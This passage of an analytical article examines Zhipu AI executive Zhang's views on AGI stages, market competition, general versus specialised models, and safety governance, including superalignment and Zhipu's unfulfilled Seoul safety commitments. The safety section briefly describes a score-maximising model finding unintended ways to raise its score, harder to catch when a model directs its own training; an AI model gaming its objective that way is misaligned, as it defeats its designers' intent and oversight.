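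He also describes Zhipu's five-level path, which fits this definition badly because a model could match the average person at every task without reaching the last two levels. The levels are learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. Zhang places today's models around the middle of the self-learning stage and says they plainly lack self-awareness. Behavioural tests, however, cannot easily show whether a system is conscious or only talks as though it were.

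The company uses more guarded language with investors. Its annual results list "substantial uncertainties in the future realization of AGI" among the principal risks. Zhang concedes that nobody can guarantee complete success while the nature of intelligence is still poorly understood.

Zhang expects the number of companies building general models to shrink, because each needs enormous amounts of computing power, data and talent. But he doesn't expect only one to survive while the technology is changing fast, because companies can try different approaches and a growing market has room for several. One company could take everything later, when innovation slows and the leader's advantages compound. He makes a similar argument about prices. Face recognition became a low-margin business once it was 97% or 98% accurate and further gains hardly mattered, and he thinks large models are still far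 from that point.

Zhipu's own history only partly supports the argument about prices. In 2025, when the technology was improving very quickly, DeepSeek took a large share of Zhipu's customers with a much cheaper model. GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.2 then won customers partly because they cost a fraction of what Anthropic charged. But Zhipu raised its prices sharply in 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. Rapid progress seems to protect margins only for companies near the front, and a company can lose that place quickly, as R1 showed.

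Zhang is firmest in rejecting separate models for fields such as medicine or law, and calls the case for them "something of a false proposition". He argues that anyone with specialised data could add it to the training of a general model, which would then often do better than a small specialised model.

Zhang's view is weakest on access to data, because a hospital or bank may refuse to hand its records to a model developer. Many of Zhipu's customers pay to have its models installed on their own machines so that they can keep control of their data. A small model may also be good enough for a narrow task and much cheaper to run. Still, Zhipu's results since 2025 favour Zhang's view, at least for coding. The company did better once it stopped dividing its effort among separate models and trained one large model on everything.

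Zhang is relaxed about AI's effect on people. He accepts that it poses a real challenge because it can converse almost as an equal and may know more than the average person. But he says that people have adapted to every earlier upheaval and that AI may even speed up human evolution. He offers no evidence that this upheaval will resemble earlier ones, and his goal of building AI that matches people in all areas is a reason to think it might not.

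### Safety, and where Zhang differs from Tang

Speaking in Changsha, Zhang named four tasks that remain on the way to AGI. The first is long, open-ended work such as developing software, which may have no standard answer. The second is building systems of agents that divide up work as human colleagues do. The third is building models that train themselves, turning computing power into "fuel" for their own evolution. The fourth is safety governance.

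Zhang said that work on superintelligence should advance together with work on superalignment, the problem of making AI systems that are more capable than people act as people intend. He wants developers to write ethics and law into a model's value function, the measure of success that the model learns to pursue. This is difficult because laws use words such as "reasonable" that leave room for judgement, and a model trained to maximise a score can find ways to raise it that its designers never intended. Zhang's third task makes the fourth harder, since people have fewer chances to notice such a fault when a model directs its own training.

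Zhipu had already made more specific promises in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories on the UK government's list. The signatories agreed to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models, define the point at which those risks would become intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Each was to publish a framework for doing this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a US group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind in 2025, and Zhipu was not among them.

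王 and colleagues report no such limit from the Changsha speech. They describe "trustworthy" as the speech's key word, but connect it mainly with Zhipu's independence from foreign technology. That kind of trust matters to a customer worried about sanctions but has no bearing on whether a model will behave safely.

Zhang's first three tasks closely follow a letter that Tang Jie sent to employees on 11 July 2026. Zhou summarises Tang's new priorities as long tasks, fully autonomous agent systems and self-evolution. The letter also announced a research programme called "Touch High", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). The research direction Zhang presented in November was therefore one that Tang had set out four months earlier. Safety governance is not among the three priorities Zhou lists.

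Tang also made the best-known defence of open models from within Zhipu. Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang argues AI becomes secure through openness, not barriers. He made this argument as Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. In the Xueqiu interview, Zhang praises DeepSeek for giving its technology away to researchers and industry and says this had a huge impact on the market, but he does not argue that it made AI safer.
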